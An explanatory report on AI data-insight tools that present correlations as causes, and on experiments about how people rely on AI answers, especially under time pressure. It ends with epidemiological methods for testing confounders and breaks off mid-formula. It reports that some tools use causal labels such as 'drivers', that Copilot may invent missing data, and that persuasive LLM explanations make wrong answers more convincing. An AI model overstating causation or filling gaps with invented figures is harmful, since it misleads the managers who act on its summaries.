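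In the last step, the tool puts the finding into words. Older tools fill in a template such as "As A decreases, B tends to increase." Tableau Pulse, a newer product that sends users updates on business figures, uses conventional statistical software to detect and rank the facts, and a language model then summarizes the most relevant ones. This should reduce errors in the numbers, but it doesn't establish a cause, because the language model receives the same associations that a template would.

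### Why a long search turns up chance findings

A table with 46 columns contains 1,035 pairs of columns (46 × 45 ÷ 2). Suppose 1,000 of these pairs are unrelated, and the software reports every pair that passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Each unrelated pair has a 5% chance of passing, so the software will report about 50 of them (1,000 × 0.05) by chance. If the other pairs include 20 real relationships and the test detects 16 of them, the list will have about 66 entries, and about three in four will be due to chance.

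Ranking the list by strength helps when the real relationships are strong and the table has many rows. With few rows, it can make things worse. If each column holds 12 monthly figures, the strongest correlation among 1,000 unrelated pairs will typically be about 0.8. With 50 rows, it would be a little under 0.5. An analyst who had picked one pair in advance would have good reason to take a correlation of 0.8 seriously, but a manager who sees it at the top of an automated list has much less reason to, and may not know how many pairs the software tried.

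One standard remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so that each of 1,000 pairs has to pass at 0.005%. This keeps the chance of even one false finding to about 5%, but it misses weaker relationships that are real. Tableau Pulse limits its search to the columns an analyst has selected for a metric, and checks that metric for correlation with at most five others. Explain Data tests each explanation on a data point that it left out when fitting the model, and adjusts the score in case a column predicts that point by luck.

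None of these remedies deals with confounding. In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2021) compiled a table of 258 facts about each US state, covering demographics, health care and education. Of the 33,153 possible pairs, 1,522 had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. Chance cannot account for these, because with only about 50 states, a search through that many unrelated pairs would be unlikely to find even one correlation so strong. Almost all of the 1,522 would therefore survive a stricter significance threshold, but many of them probably exist because richer states differ from poorer ones in dozens of ways.

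### Teenage pregnancy and maths scores

Law and colleagues give the example of a Tableau user who notices that Massachusetts has the highest average maths score of any state on the ACT, a college entrance test, and asks Explain Data for an explanation. The tool returns the rate of teenage pregnancy, with a scatterplot in which states with lower rates tend to have higher scores.

One sentence of the text around the chart describes the pattern among the states and another calls it a correlation, but neither uses a causal verb. Law and colleagues still read the answer as suggesting that few teenage pregnancies may lead to high maths scores. Most users would probably read it the same way, because they had asked for an explanation.

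Household income could plausibly influence both teenage pregnancy and test scores. Selection could matter too, because in a state where the ACT is optional, the students who choose to take it may be stronger than average. Explain Data can suggest income if the table has a column for it, but only as another item on the list. The software adds columns one at a time, so it does not check whether teenage pregnancy still predicts scores among states with similar incomes.

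Tableau's data scientist gives a lighter example from a survey of more than 500 rock climbers. Just over half of those who had recently climbed a very hard grade of boulder said they did not climb with ropes, compared with 30% of all the climbers. The data scientist concludes that the way to resemble the stronger climbers is to give up ropes and concentrate on boulders. This may be partly a joke, since the same post says that growing 8 cm taller would also help, but it is still causal advice based on a difference between two percentages. Later, the data scientist warns that the software cannot determine whether strength lets people climb hard boulders or climbing hard boulders makes people strong.

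### What vendors tell users about causes

Tableau's *How Explain Data Works* gives the most explicit warning, stating that Explain Data cannot tell users what causes a relationship and is not a statistical testing tool. But Tableau promotes the feature as a way for anyone to ask "Why?" questions about their data. A manager who clicks on a bar in a chart may never open the help page that contains the warning.

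Microsoft's page on explaining increases says users can "discover the cause with just a few clicks" and has no warning about causation. A related feature searches for anomalies (unexpected spikes and dips) and then for other movements in the data that correlate with them. Microsoft's *Find Insights in your reports (preview)* calls the results "possible explanations ranked by strength". "Possible" is a hedge, but "strength" refers to the statistical pattern, and a reader could easily take it to mean how likely the explanation is to be right.

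Amazon uses similar language. AWS's *Using contribution analysis for key drivers* says that a "key driver" helps to explain what caused an anomaly. The method finds the categories that contributed most to a change, such as the customers who account for most of a spike in sales. Amazon added "why" questions in 2022, and AWS's *New question types for Amazon QuickSight Q* described answering them with the same kind of contribution analysis. Tableau Pulse also lists "top drivers", which it defines as the categories that changed most in the same direction as the total. In ordinary English a driver is a cause, so a user who has not read the definition will probably take the label as a causal claim.

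Assistants built on language models differ more widely. Microsoft's *Create a Fabric data agent* describes an assistant that turns plain-English questions into database queries. It gives "What is the root cause of our sales spike?" as an example of an out-of-scope question, because the agent does not perform causal inference. Another Microsoft product is supposed to find causes in a few clicks.

Databricks, a data company, takes the opposite approach to the Fabric agent. Its *Agent mode in Genie spaces* describes an assistant that plans an investigation, runs several queries, learns from each result and continues until it has enough evidence. Databricks says in an announcement that the assistant can explain why customers left and find root causes. An agent that checks several explanations can do better than a ranked list, since it could adjust for any confounder the firm has recorded. But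 each extra query is another comparison, and an agent that stops when it finds a convincing pattern is more likely to stop at one that arose by chance.

Other warnings concern the accuracy of the figures. In its introduction to Copilot, Power BI's language-model assistant, Microsoft cautions that poorly prepared data can lead to inaccurate or misleading output. On a separate help page, Microsoft adds that Copilot may invent data to fill in missing values. Neither warning covers a sentence like "The webinar lifts renewals by 18 points", in which the figure is correct but the verb "lifts" wrongly presents a correlation as a cause.

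### Testing a chart and a warning

Law and colleagues tested whether the way a tool presents such an answer affects what people believe. They started with 90 causal claims based on strong correlations in their table of US states and had 100 people rate how reasonable each sounded. From these they chose three reasonable claims, three unreasonable ones and three that were hard to judge. All 20 people who rated the claim that low employment may lead to high poverty found it reasonable. One of the unreasonable claims was that low obesity may lead to high house prices.

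In the first experiment, 200 people recruited online each saw nine questions, such as why Mississippi's poverty rate is so high, each with an answer that appeared to come from a question-answering system. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four designs. The first group saw only the causal claim. The second also saw a scatterplot of the two quantities, and the third saw the claim, the scatterplot and a sentence describing the correlation. The fourth saw all of this and a warning that the chart showed only correlation, not causation. Participants rated their agreement with each claim from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

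At the end, everyone saw a new scatterplot of child mortality against an unnamed "Variable X". They rated whether the scatterplot implied that X was a factor leading to high child mortality. Hiding the name prevented people from relying on what they already knew. The table gives the average ratings.

| Answer design | Reasonable claims | Hard-to-judge claims | Unreasonable claims | "The scatterplot implies" a cause |
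|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.95 | 0.04 | −1.44 | 1.82 |
| Claim and scatterplot | 2.04 | 0.87 | −0.47 | 1.88 |
| Claim, scatterplot and description | 2.13 | 1.20 | −0.26 | 1.60 |
| Claim, scatterplot, description and warning | 1.65 | 0.62 | −0.55 | 1.02 |

Adding a scatterplot raised agreement with the unreasonable claims by about one point, from −1.44 to −0.47, though on average participants still leaned towards rejecting them. Agreement with the hard-to-judge claims rose slightly less, and agreement with the reasonable claims, which people already accepted, did not change significantly. A real correlation justifies some increase in agreement, but the researchers had picked these pairs for their strong correlations, as an insight tool would, and any one such pair is weak evidence when the table contains 1,522 of them.

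The warning lowered agreement with the reasonable claims from 2.13 to 1.65, a statistically significant drop. Agreement with the unreasonable claims fell from −0.26 to −0.55, which was not significant. The experiment does not establish that the warning made people doubt the reasonable claims more than the unreasonable ones. Ratings of the unreasonable claims varied about twice as much from person to person, so by a rough calculation the warning's effect on them could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of nearly half a point. Agreement with the hard-to-judge claims fell more than agreement with the reasonable ones, but that drop was not significant either.

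There is firmer evidence that the warning did not cancel the chart's effect. People who saw the scatterplot, the description and the warning agreed with the unreasonable claims significantly more than people who saw the claim alone. A company that adds a chart with a disclaimer to its tool's answers may leave users more credulous than if it had added neither.

The warning reduced how strongly people agreed that the final scatterplot implied a cause, to 1.02 compared with 1.60 or more in the other groups. But people who had just seen nine warnings still tended to agree. Across all four groups, 46% explained their agreement by saying that the scatterplot showed a correlation, and only 8.5% objected that correlation is not causation.

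Law and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 new participants and nine reasonable claims, and found no significant differences between the designs on either the claims or the final scatterplot. Participants trusted the system more than in the first experiment (1.70 against 0.71 on the same scale), and 35 of them reported a flaw in its reasoning, compared with 97 before. Law and colleagues suggest that people ignored the warning because they saw no reason in the answers to think it applied.

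If that is right, warnings may work least well on the tools where users most need them. Users are more careful when they see obviously silly answers. A language model with some general knowledge could drop the silly answers and keep the plausible ones, without any better evidence for them. Its users would then be in much the same position as the participants in the second experiment.

The quality of the data limits how much we can conclude from these results. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 123 people who misread the final scatterplot or wrote nonsense, and recruited others until they had 200. Because those checks came after people had seen the answers, the exclusions could have made the four groups differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. The warning always appeared with a scatterplot and a description, so its effect on a claim shown without them is unknown.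 The answers were single sentences from a template, each naming one factor, and participants, unlike chatbot users, could not ask follow-up questions.

### Bars, dots and what people already believe

The type of chart also affects how causal a pattern looks. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) gave 136 people the same invented data, with a correlation of 0.6, as a bar graph, line graph, scatterplot or short text. They relabelled the data to cover four topics, such as how often students eat breakfast and their grades. The bar graph and the text divided the cases into two groups and gave the average for each. Participants wrote their conclusions, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a causal statement, such as that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

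| Format | Average agreement with the causal statement | Written conclusions that were causal |
|---|---|---|
| Bar graph | 77 | 34% |
| Text | 71 | 39% |
| Line graph | 68 | 18% |
| Scatterplot | 67 | 21% |

Sentences that give the average for each of two groups, like "Attendees renewed at 84% and other customers at 66%", contain no causal wording, yet Xiong and colleagues found that 39% of the conclusions people drew from such a text were causal. They did not compare this wording with "is associated with", so plain averages may still be the safer choice, but they do not prevent causal readings.

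A second experiment, with 129 people and variables called only X and Y, varied how much a chart grouped the data. Average agreement with the causal statement was 85 when the chart divided the cases into two groups, 83 with eight groups and 64 with sixteen. This is relevant to insight tools because they often work with grouped data, and Explain Data cannot run on individual records. However, agreement that X and Y were correlated fell similarly, from 92 to 70, so people may have seen a weaker pattern in the more detailed charts rather than reasoned more carefully about it.

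Changing the type of chart is therefore a limited remedy. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) also points out that the illusion appeared with every type of chart and that designers cannot remove it just by avoiding some of them. In the first experiment by Xiong and colleagues, how plausible the causal link sounded accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in causal ratings as the choice between bars, lines, dots and text.

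Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, measured such beliefs separately. Without showing any data, they asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much an increase in one thing would cause an increase in another, for 56 pairs. For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 of 92 people chose the lowest score. For alcohol consumption and liver disorders, 85 chose one of the two highest. A new group of 229 people then answered the same questions while looking at charts that showed anything from no association to a strong one.

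Both earlier beliefs and the charts influenced people's answers. Charts showing a strong association rather than none raised the average rating by about 1.3 points for pairs that people had thought unlikely to be causal, and by about 1.0 for pairs they had thought likely. Law and colleagues' scatterplots likewise had their largest effects on claims that people did not already accept. This may be partly because ratings near the top of a scale have little room to rise. The question's wording, how much one thing "will" cause another, also invites a causal answer.

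Users often hope an insight tool will show them a surprising connection. Tableau's data scientist recommends automated search partly because it tries even "silly" combinations of columns and sometimes finds startling connections. Those findings are the most likely to result from chance or confounding, and they are also the ones where a chart changes people's minds most.

These experiments all used bare charts, short descriptions or template answers. A language model can add a reason, for example that states with fewer teenage pregnancies keep more girls in school. Explanations misled people in the quiz about smoking and cancer. If a language model's explanations have a similar effect when added to a ranked list of correlations, experiments with template answers will understate how persuasive the newer tools are.

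## How much do decision makers rely on an AI's account, especially when hurried?

Agreeing with an AI's statement is different from acting on it. A manager who finds "The webinar lifts renewals" plausible may still ask an analyst to check it, or may approve the budget at once because the meeting starts in ten minutes. Researchers use "reliance" to mean following an AI's output. Several teams have tested whether people rely on AI more when short of time, and their results depend partly on how they measured reliance.

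### Measuring reliance

"Weight of advice" is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Suppose a manager guesses that a webinar raises renewals by 2 points, reads an AI estimate of 18 and settles on 10. The manager has moved 8 of the 16 points, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if the manager ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely.

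*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3. It also cites 0.5 as a rational weight for well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate. Averaging two equally good estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. But if the manager and the AI have both looked only at the renewal rates of attendees and other customers, they may make the same mistake, and averaging will not remove it.

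The weight does not show whether the person was right to change their answer. Haduong and Smith (2024) measure this with two rates in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. A low rate means they are ignoring good advice. The second is how often people kept their answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. A low rate here means they are overrelying on the AI, which means following its output when it is wrong.

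Relying more on an AI can be the right choice. If a manager working alone gets 60 of 100 questions right and an AI gets 80 right, the manager gains 20 correct answers by always following the AI, despite accepting all 20 of its mistakes. Making people more sceptical can also lead them to reject good advice. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, reports that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

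AI may let hurried people finish more work, which gives them another reason to use it. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) register an experiment and say they expect people with AI access to attempt more tasks. Measuring only accuracy per task would miss that benefit.

### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

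The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12, although its estimates were highly accurate for only about half of the images. The experts gave its advice an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small increase.

Some of that increase may not reflect greater reliance on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues kept every score between 0 and 1 by using a version of the weight that ignores whether an estimate moves toward or away from the advice. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and two weeks later the expert says 30%. The expert has moved away from the advice but still gets a score of 0.25. If a countdown makes people's estimates less consistent, it can raise this score even when they pay no more attention to the AI.

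A second analysis, which takes direction into account, predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's share rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, which supports the main result, but not conclusively. Hurried first estimates were less accurate and therefore a poorer guide to what the expert would have said two weeks later. The analysis could therefore attribute changes to the AI's figure that the expert would have made anyway.

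The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after following the AI's advice. In another 29, the advice corrected a wrong answer. Of the 38 errors, 19 occurred under time pressure and 19 without it.

These errors averaged 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes overreliance more severe. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so by a rough calculation, chance could easily produce a gap that large.

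*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper apparently based on the same 28 experts, reports that they followed the AI's advice more closely when it repeated their own mistakes, but that this tendency was weaker under time pressure. A manager who already believes that webinars work may likewise accept an AI's causal claim because it agrees with that belief, and a deadline would not necessarily make this worse.

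### Thirty seconds per question

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes their findings as important for anyone who manages people. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the experiments, which used short reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting one on others.

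In the first experiment, with 359 people and no time limit, participants without the chatbot answered 46% of questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71% correctly when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. People who consulted it followed about four in five of its wrong answers. They were also more confident than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

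In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per question and another 257 had no time limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Frequent users" are people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| Questions | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot unavailable | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Chatbot available, all participants | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
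| Frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Other participants, chatbot available | 51.5% | 34.0% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy by 13 points when the chatbot was available, but had little effect on how often people used it. They opened it on 49.9% of questions under time pressure and 53.9% without a limit. Once they had opened it, they did not follow its wrong answers more often under time pressure (72%, against 75% without a limit). Frequent users did worse even on questions where the chatbot was right. They would have done better on those questions if time pressure had only made people rely on it more.

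Part of the drop in accuracy under time pressure may not reflect poorer judgement, because Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if the person ran out of time. They conclude that a correct AI can protect people from the effects of time pressure, because accuracy fell by only 9 points among frequent users when the chatbot was right and by about 17 among the other participants. But people chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Across all participants, accuracy fell by about as much with the chatbot available as without it.

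Haduong and Smith compared time pressure with the threat of losing money. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions: a bonus of $0.50 for a correct answer, the same bonus with a loss of $0.80 for a wrong answer, and a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

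Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, or a short explanation written by ChatGPT. With either kind of explanation, people under time pressure were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was correct and less likely to keep their own when it was wrong. Both drops were statistically significant among those who read ChatGPT's explanations. Across the whole experiment, the evidence that time pressure caused these drops was clearer when the AI was wrong than when it was correct.

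Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant admitted to doing so. But hurried people accepted its correct answers less often, and greater reliance should have had the opposite effect. A better description of the results with explanations is that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. They also rushed more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds per review when they had 30.

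Participants who faced the threat of losing money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed. People who had ChatGPT's explanations again did worse on both rates. Extra care may not help much when people cannot tell what to look for, which is probably the case with fake hotel reviews.

### Deadlines of minutes and hours

Few managers have to decide in 30 seconds. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played city council members. A company that had polluted the local water offered a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a government brochure, a leaked company estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet. They had to write an essay on whether the city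 should accept the offer.

Half of the groups had 10 minutes, which participants in earlier trials had found rushed, and half had 30. Each group could use a chatbot that could read all the documents for the whole time, only the first third, only the last third, or not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments from the documents. They also earned points for citing and assessing sources, and lost points for errors. The table shows the average scores.

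| Chatbot access | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

In the rushed groups, which had 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays, though they clearly outperformed only those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own did better, but none of the differences between groups was significant on its own. The reversal between the two time limits is statistically significant.

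Given more time, people who started with the chatbot included hardly any more arguments that it had not given them, while people who started alone included about two more. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than people without it, and were worse at judging which sources to trust.

The benefit for rushed participants depended on the chatbot being reliable, and Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests in which it misrepresented a document. Essays also earned credit for a good argument whether the writer understood it or copied it from the chatbot. A manager with ten minutes might similarly give a better account of the evidence from a sound AI summary than from a stack of reports. If the summary presented a correlation as a cause, the manager would have little time to notice.

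Business judgements may also depend on how people picture a problem. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment in which 348 people evaluated startups, with or without a time limit and with or without a language model. Both the time limit and the language model significantly changed how people represented the problem. Measuring only whether people accept the AI's final answer would miss this influence.

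In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. A language model used recordings of each session to estimate how many steps the work would have taken without AI. The "offloading score" is the share of those steps that AI saved. For example, a developer who took 100 steps instead of an estimated 150 would score 0.33.

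The average score was 0.45 with a one-hour limit and 0.31 with a four-hour limit. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in more of their interactions with it (26% against 12%) and rejected it in fewer (16% against 23%). More familiar measures, such as the share of the final code that came from AI, did not differ significantly between the two time limits.

Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to test their score, not to find out whether time pressure increases reliance. They assumed from earlier research that it does, and took the higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the score works. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about time pressure than if they had chosen an established measure in advance. However, the share of steps that involved AI was also higher in the one-hour group (16% against 10%), and this simpler measure does not depend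 on estimating how the work would have gone without AI.

### When does a deadline increase reliance?

Time pressure made people's work worse in most of these experiments, but it did not always make them rely more on AI. The pathologists and the developers relied on it somewhat more, while the puzzle solvers used it about as often as when they had more time. According to Rosbach and colleagues, earlier research on automation was also mixed, with time pressure increasing reliance in some studies and reducing it in others.

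One likely reason is that using the AI saves time in some tasks and adds time in others. The pathologists already had the AI's figure in front of them, and a developer with an hour left can save much of it by asking an AI to write a feature. Someone with 30 seconds to solve a puzzle would have to spend some of that time opening a chatbot, asking the question and reading the reply. None of the teams tested this explanation directly, but it fits all four results on short deadlines and coding apart from the hotel reviews, where hurry seems to have affected judgement more than reliance.

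A sentence at the top of a dashboard is more like the AI's estimate on the pathologists' screen. Reading "The webinar lifts renewals by 18 points" takes a few seconds, but checking whether large customers were more likely to attend could take an afternoon. A deadline would therefore probably make people rely more on the summary. The increase could be small, though, because the pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own even without a countdown.

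Weight of advice would be hard to measure with AI-written data summaries, because it requires a first estimate made without the AI. A manager who reads the summary before the figures may never form one.

### What an explanation adds

Most of the experiments on short deadlines gave people an answer with little or no text, whereas data narratives are written in prose and often include a reason. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such prose, without a time limit. The 320 participants each made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and some facts about the person. Three-quarters also read an explanation from the model, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

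People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. A persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect, and an extremely persuasive one seemed to have a smaller one. None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right.

People could follow an AI more often and become only slightly more accurate. Suppose the AI is right on 14 of 20 questions, close to its actual rate. If an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often on every question, they gain 0.7 correct answers and lose 0.3. Accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The increase would have to be more than twice as large on the questions the AI gets wrong than on those it gets right for accuracy to stay exactly the same.

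Marusich and colleagues found signs of such an imbalance. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction were fairly good at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Those who also saw an explanation relied on the AI more, and much of the extra reliance came on questions where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs replication. If it holds up, an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without helping people recognise that it is wrong.

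In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT's explanations helped people who were not under pressure both to accept correct answers and to reject wrong ones, but added pressure cancelled the benefit. These participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas Marusich and colleagues showed the AI's prediction from the start, as a dashboard would. This could explain why only Marusich's participants became less discerning, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

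Explanations that people like do not always change their decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Martens and others in which general readers nearly always found narrative explanations more convincing than technical ones. The narratives also helped readers understand the AI's reasoning better, but did not affect how often they agreed with its decision. A manager's praise for a clear AI report is therefore poor evidence of whether the manager will act on it.

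### When nobody can check the answer

The researchers could score nearly all of these tasks because they knew the right answers, such as the percentage of tumour cells, whether each student had passed and which reviews were fake. A manager who reads that a webinar lifts renewals has no known answer to check that claim against. The firm may learn nothing until the next contracts come up for renewal, and by then its prices and competitors may have changed too.

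Feedback seems to help people use AI well. In a third experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 participants, one group earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. The experiment did not test money and feedback separately, but money alone did little for the people judging hotel reviews, who received no feedback after two practice questions. If feedback was the main reason, managers judging causal claims will get less of that help than the puzzle solvers did.

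Haduong and Smith describe a survey by Gazit and colleagues (2023) in which business managers under another kind of pressure, responsibility, used AI advice less appropriately. The survey asked managers how they would behave and did not observe them, so it is uncertain how well it predicts real decisions.

The labels "right" and "wrong" do not fit advice based on an unsupported causal claim very well. Suppose an AI has only the two renewal rates and writes that the webinar lifts renewals, and a later experiment shows that it does. By Haduong and Smith's measures, a manager who accepted the claim was right to do so. But the two rates could not have shown that the webinar lifts renewals, and the manager would have accepted the same claim about a webinar that had no effect. The sensible response was to leave the question open and ask for a better comparison, but a study that offers only two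 answers cannot record that response.

None of these experiments gave people an AI-written account of correlational data and then recorded what they concluded about causes or chose to do. Zhi and colleagues came closest to an ordinary decision, with conflicting documents, a deadline and no single correct verdict, but they scored arguments and did not look for causal errors. The experiment on scatterplots and warnings measured belief in causal claims from an apparently automated system, but it involved no decision or deadline. This research therefore does not show how often a hurried manager would act on an unsupported causal claim, and the reliance rates for puzzles or tumour cells cannot be used as an estimate.

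## How can an assistant propose and test other explanations?

A manager with ten minutes before a meeting is unlikely to investigate who attended the webinar and why. An assistant with access to the customer records could do much of that work before it writes about the webinar's effect. Epidemiologists often have to study causes without experiments, and their usual procedure suits this task.

### From a question to a comparison

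Applied to the webinar, the procedure has six steps.

1. State the causal question: "Would the same customers renew more often if the firm got them all to attend?" The question "Is attendance related to renewal?" is only about the data.
2. Draw the plausible causes as arrows. One arrow runs from customer size to attendance, perhaps because large customers have more staff to send, and another runs from size to renewal. Whether an arrow runs from attendance to renewal is what the firm wants to know.
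3. List the common causes of attendance and renewal. Candidates are customer size, attentive account managers and an early decision to renew.
4. Check which of these the data contain. The firm records size but not the other two.
5. Adjust for the ones it records. Within each customer size, the gap in renewal rates is zero.
6. Say what remains. Account managers and early decisions could still distort the comparison.

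The zero in step 5 does not prove that the webinar is useless. If account managers had pressed their least satisfied clients to attend, those clients' higher risk of leaving could hide a real benefit.

An assistant should list possible common causes before it looks at the column names, or it will probably consider only what the firm records. *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses* adds that a list made in advance helps researchers judge whether a dataset is good enough for the question. People who know the business can also correct the arrows in a causal diagram. *Reflection on modern methods* describes drawing such diagrams with health experts. The experts brainstorm, refine the diagram for one outcome, comment on a version that the researchers drew from the literature, and then reconcile the versions.

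The choice of confounders can change the answer a great deal. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) describes the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack. Among the men on placebo, those who took their pills reliably had a death rate 13.1 percentage points lower than those who did not. The pills had no active ingredient, so most of the gap presumably came from differences between the men. The original team adjusted for the confounders it had chosen and still found a gap of 9.4 points. Decades later, researchers chose better confounders, used better methods, and reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

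### Why a longer list can be worse

Adjusting for everything in the database can hide a real effect. Suppose the rows in the firm's table were labeled "heavy" and "light" users of the product in the month after the webinar, instead of "large" and "small" customers, with every number unchanged. Suppose also that attending raised the share of heavy users from one in five to four in five. Attending would then raise the renewal rate from 66% to 84%. Adjusting for use would hide this entire 18-point effect, because the gap within each row would still be zero.

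The assistant can't tell these two cases apart by calculating from the table. It has to know that a webinar can change how much a customer uses a product but not how large the customer is. If the data include dates, it can adjust for use before the webinar, which would not hide the webinar's effect. When a dataset does not show the order of events, Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, suggest that reporting the result both with and without the adjustment can be best.

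Adjusting for a common effect of two unrelated variables can create an association between them. Suppose the firm assigned the webinar by coin toss, the webinar had no effect, and 375 of the 500 customers in each group renewed. The firm then sent a thank-you gift to every customer who attended or renewed. All 500 attendees got one, and 75% of them renewed. Only 375 non-attendees got one, all of whom qualified by renewing. If an analyst adjusts for the gift by comparing only customers who received it, the webinar appears to lower renewals by 25 percentage points. The deleted records in the earlier example caused bias in the same way, since whether a record survived depended on both attendance and renewal.

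Adjusting for some variables from before the webinar can also make the bias larger. Suppose customers in some time zones could attend during office hours, and time zone has no other connection with renewal. Comparing only customers in the same time zone removes a harmless reason for differences in attendance, so more of the remaining differences come from hidden confounders such as account managers. Time zone would be more useful as an instrumental variable.

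To avoid most of these errors, Inoue and colleagues recommend adjusting for anything that precedes the supposed cause and affects the cause, the outcome or both, except instrumental variables. They also recommend including stand-ins for common causes that nobody measured. If the firm does not record how attentive its account managers are, for example, the number of clients per manager might serve as a stand-in.

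One study tried several rules for choosing which variables to adjust for, using data from 1,461 Americans to see whether low income in 1971 was associated with death by 1992. Its assumed causal diagram called for adjusting for age, sex, race, education and physical activity, which gave a risk ratio of 1.27, meaning that people with low incomes were 1.27 times as likely to die. Leaving out education raised the ratio to 1.41, while adding smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure to the original list raised it only to 1.32. In this case, omitting a confounder changed the estimate more than including some extra variables, so an assistant should have a reason for each variable it adjusts for rather than just keep the list short.

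Researchers often don't follow their own causal diagrams. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 diagrams from four journals and found that 39 did not match the adjustments in the published analysis. Most omissions of variables that the diagram called for were due to missing data. In 23 cases the researchers adjusted for variables that the diagram did not call for, and 16 of those cases involved variables that the diagram showed were not confounders. Deng and Du did not check how much these differences changed the results. An assistant could at least compare a diagram with an analysis and list the differences.

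### If nobody recorded customer size

If the assistant has only the two renewal rates, it cannot adjust for size, but it can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the gap. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced a measure of this called the E-value. It is the minimum strength of association, expressed as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the supposed cause and the outcome to fully explain their association.

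The observed risk ratio (RR) is 0.84 / 0.66 = 1.27. Two more ratios describe the confounder: *a* is how many times as common it is among attendees as among other customers, and *r* is how many times as likely it makes renewal. The most that it can inflate the observed ratio is a factor of

B = (a × r) / (a + r − 1).

To get the E-value, VanderWeele and Ding set *a* and *r* to the same number, E, and ask how large E must be for B to equal the observed ratio. That gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and the solution is

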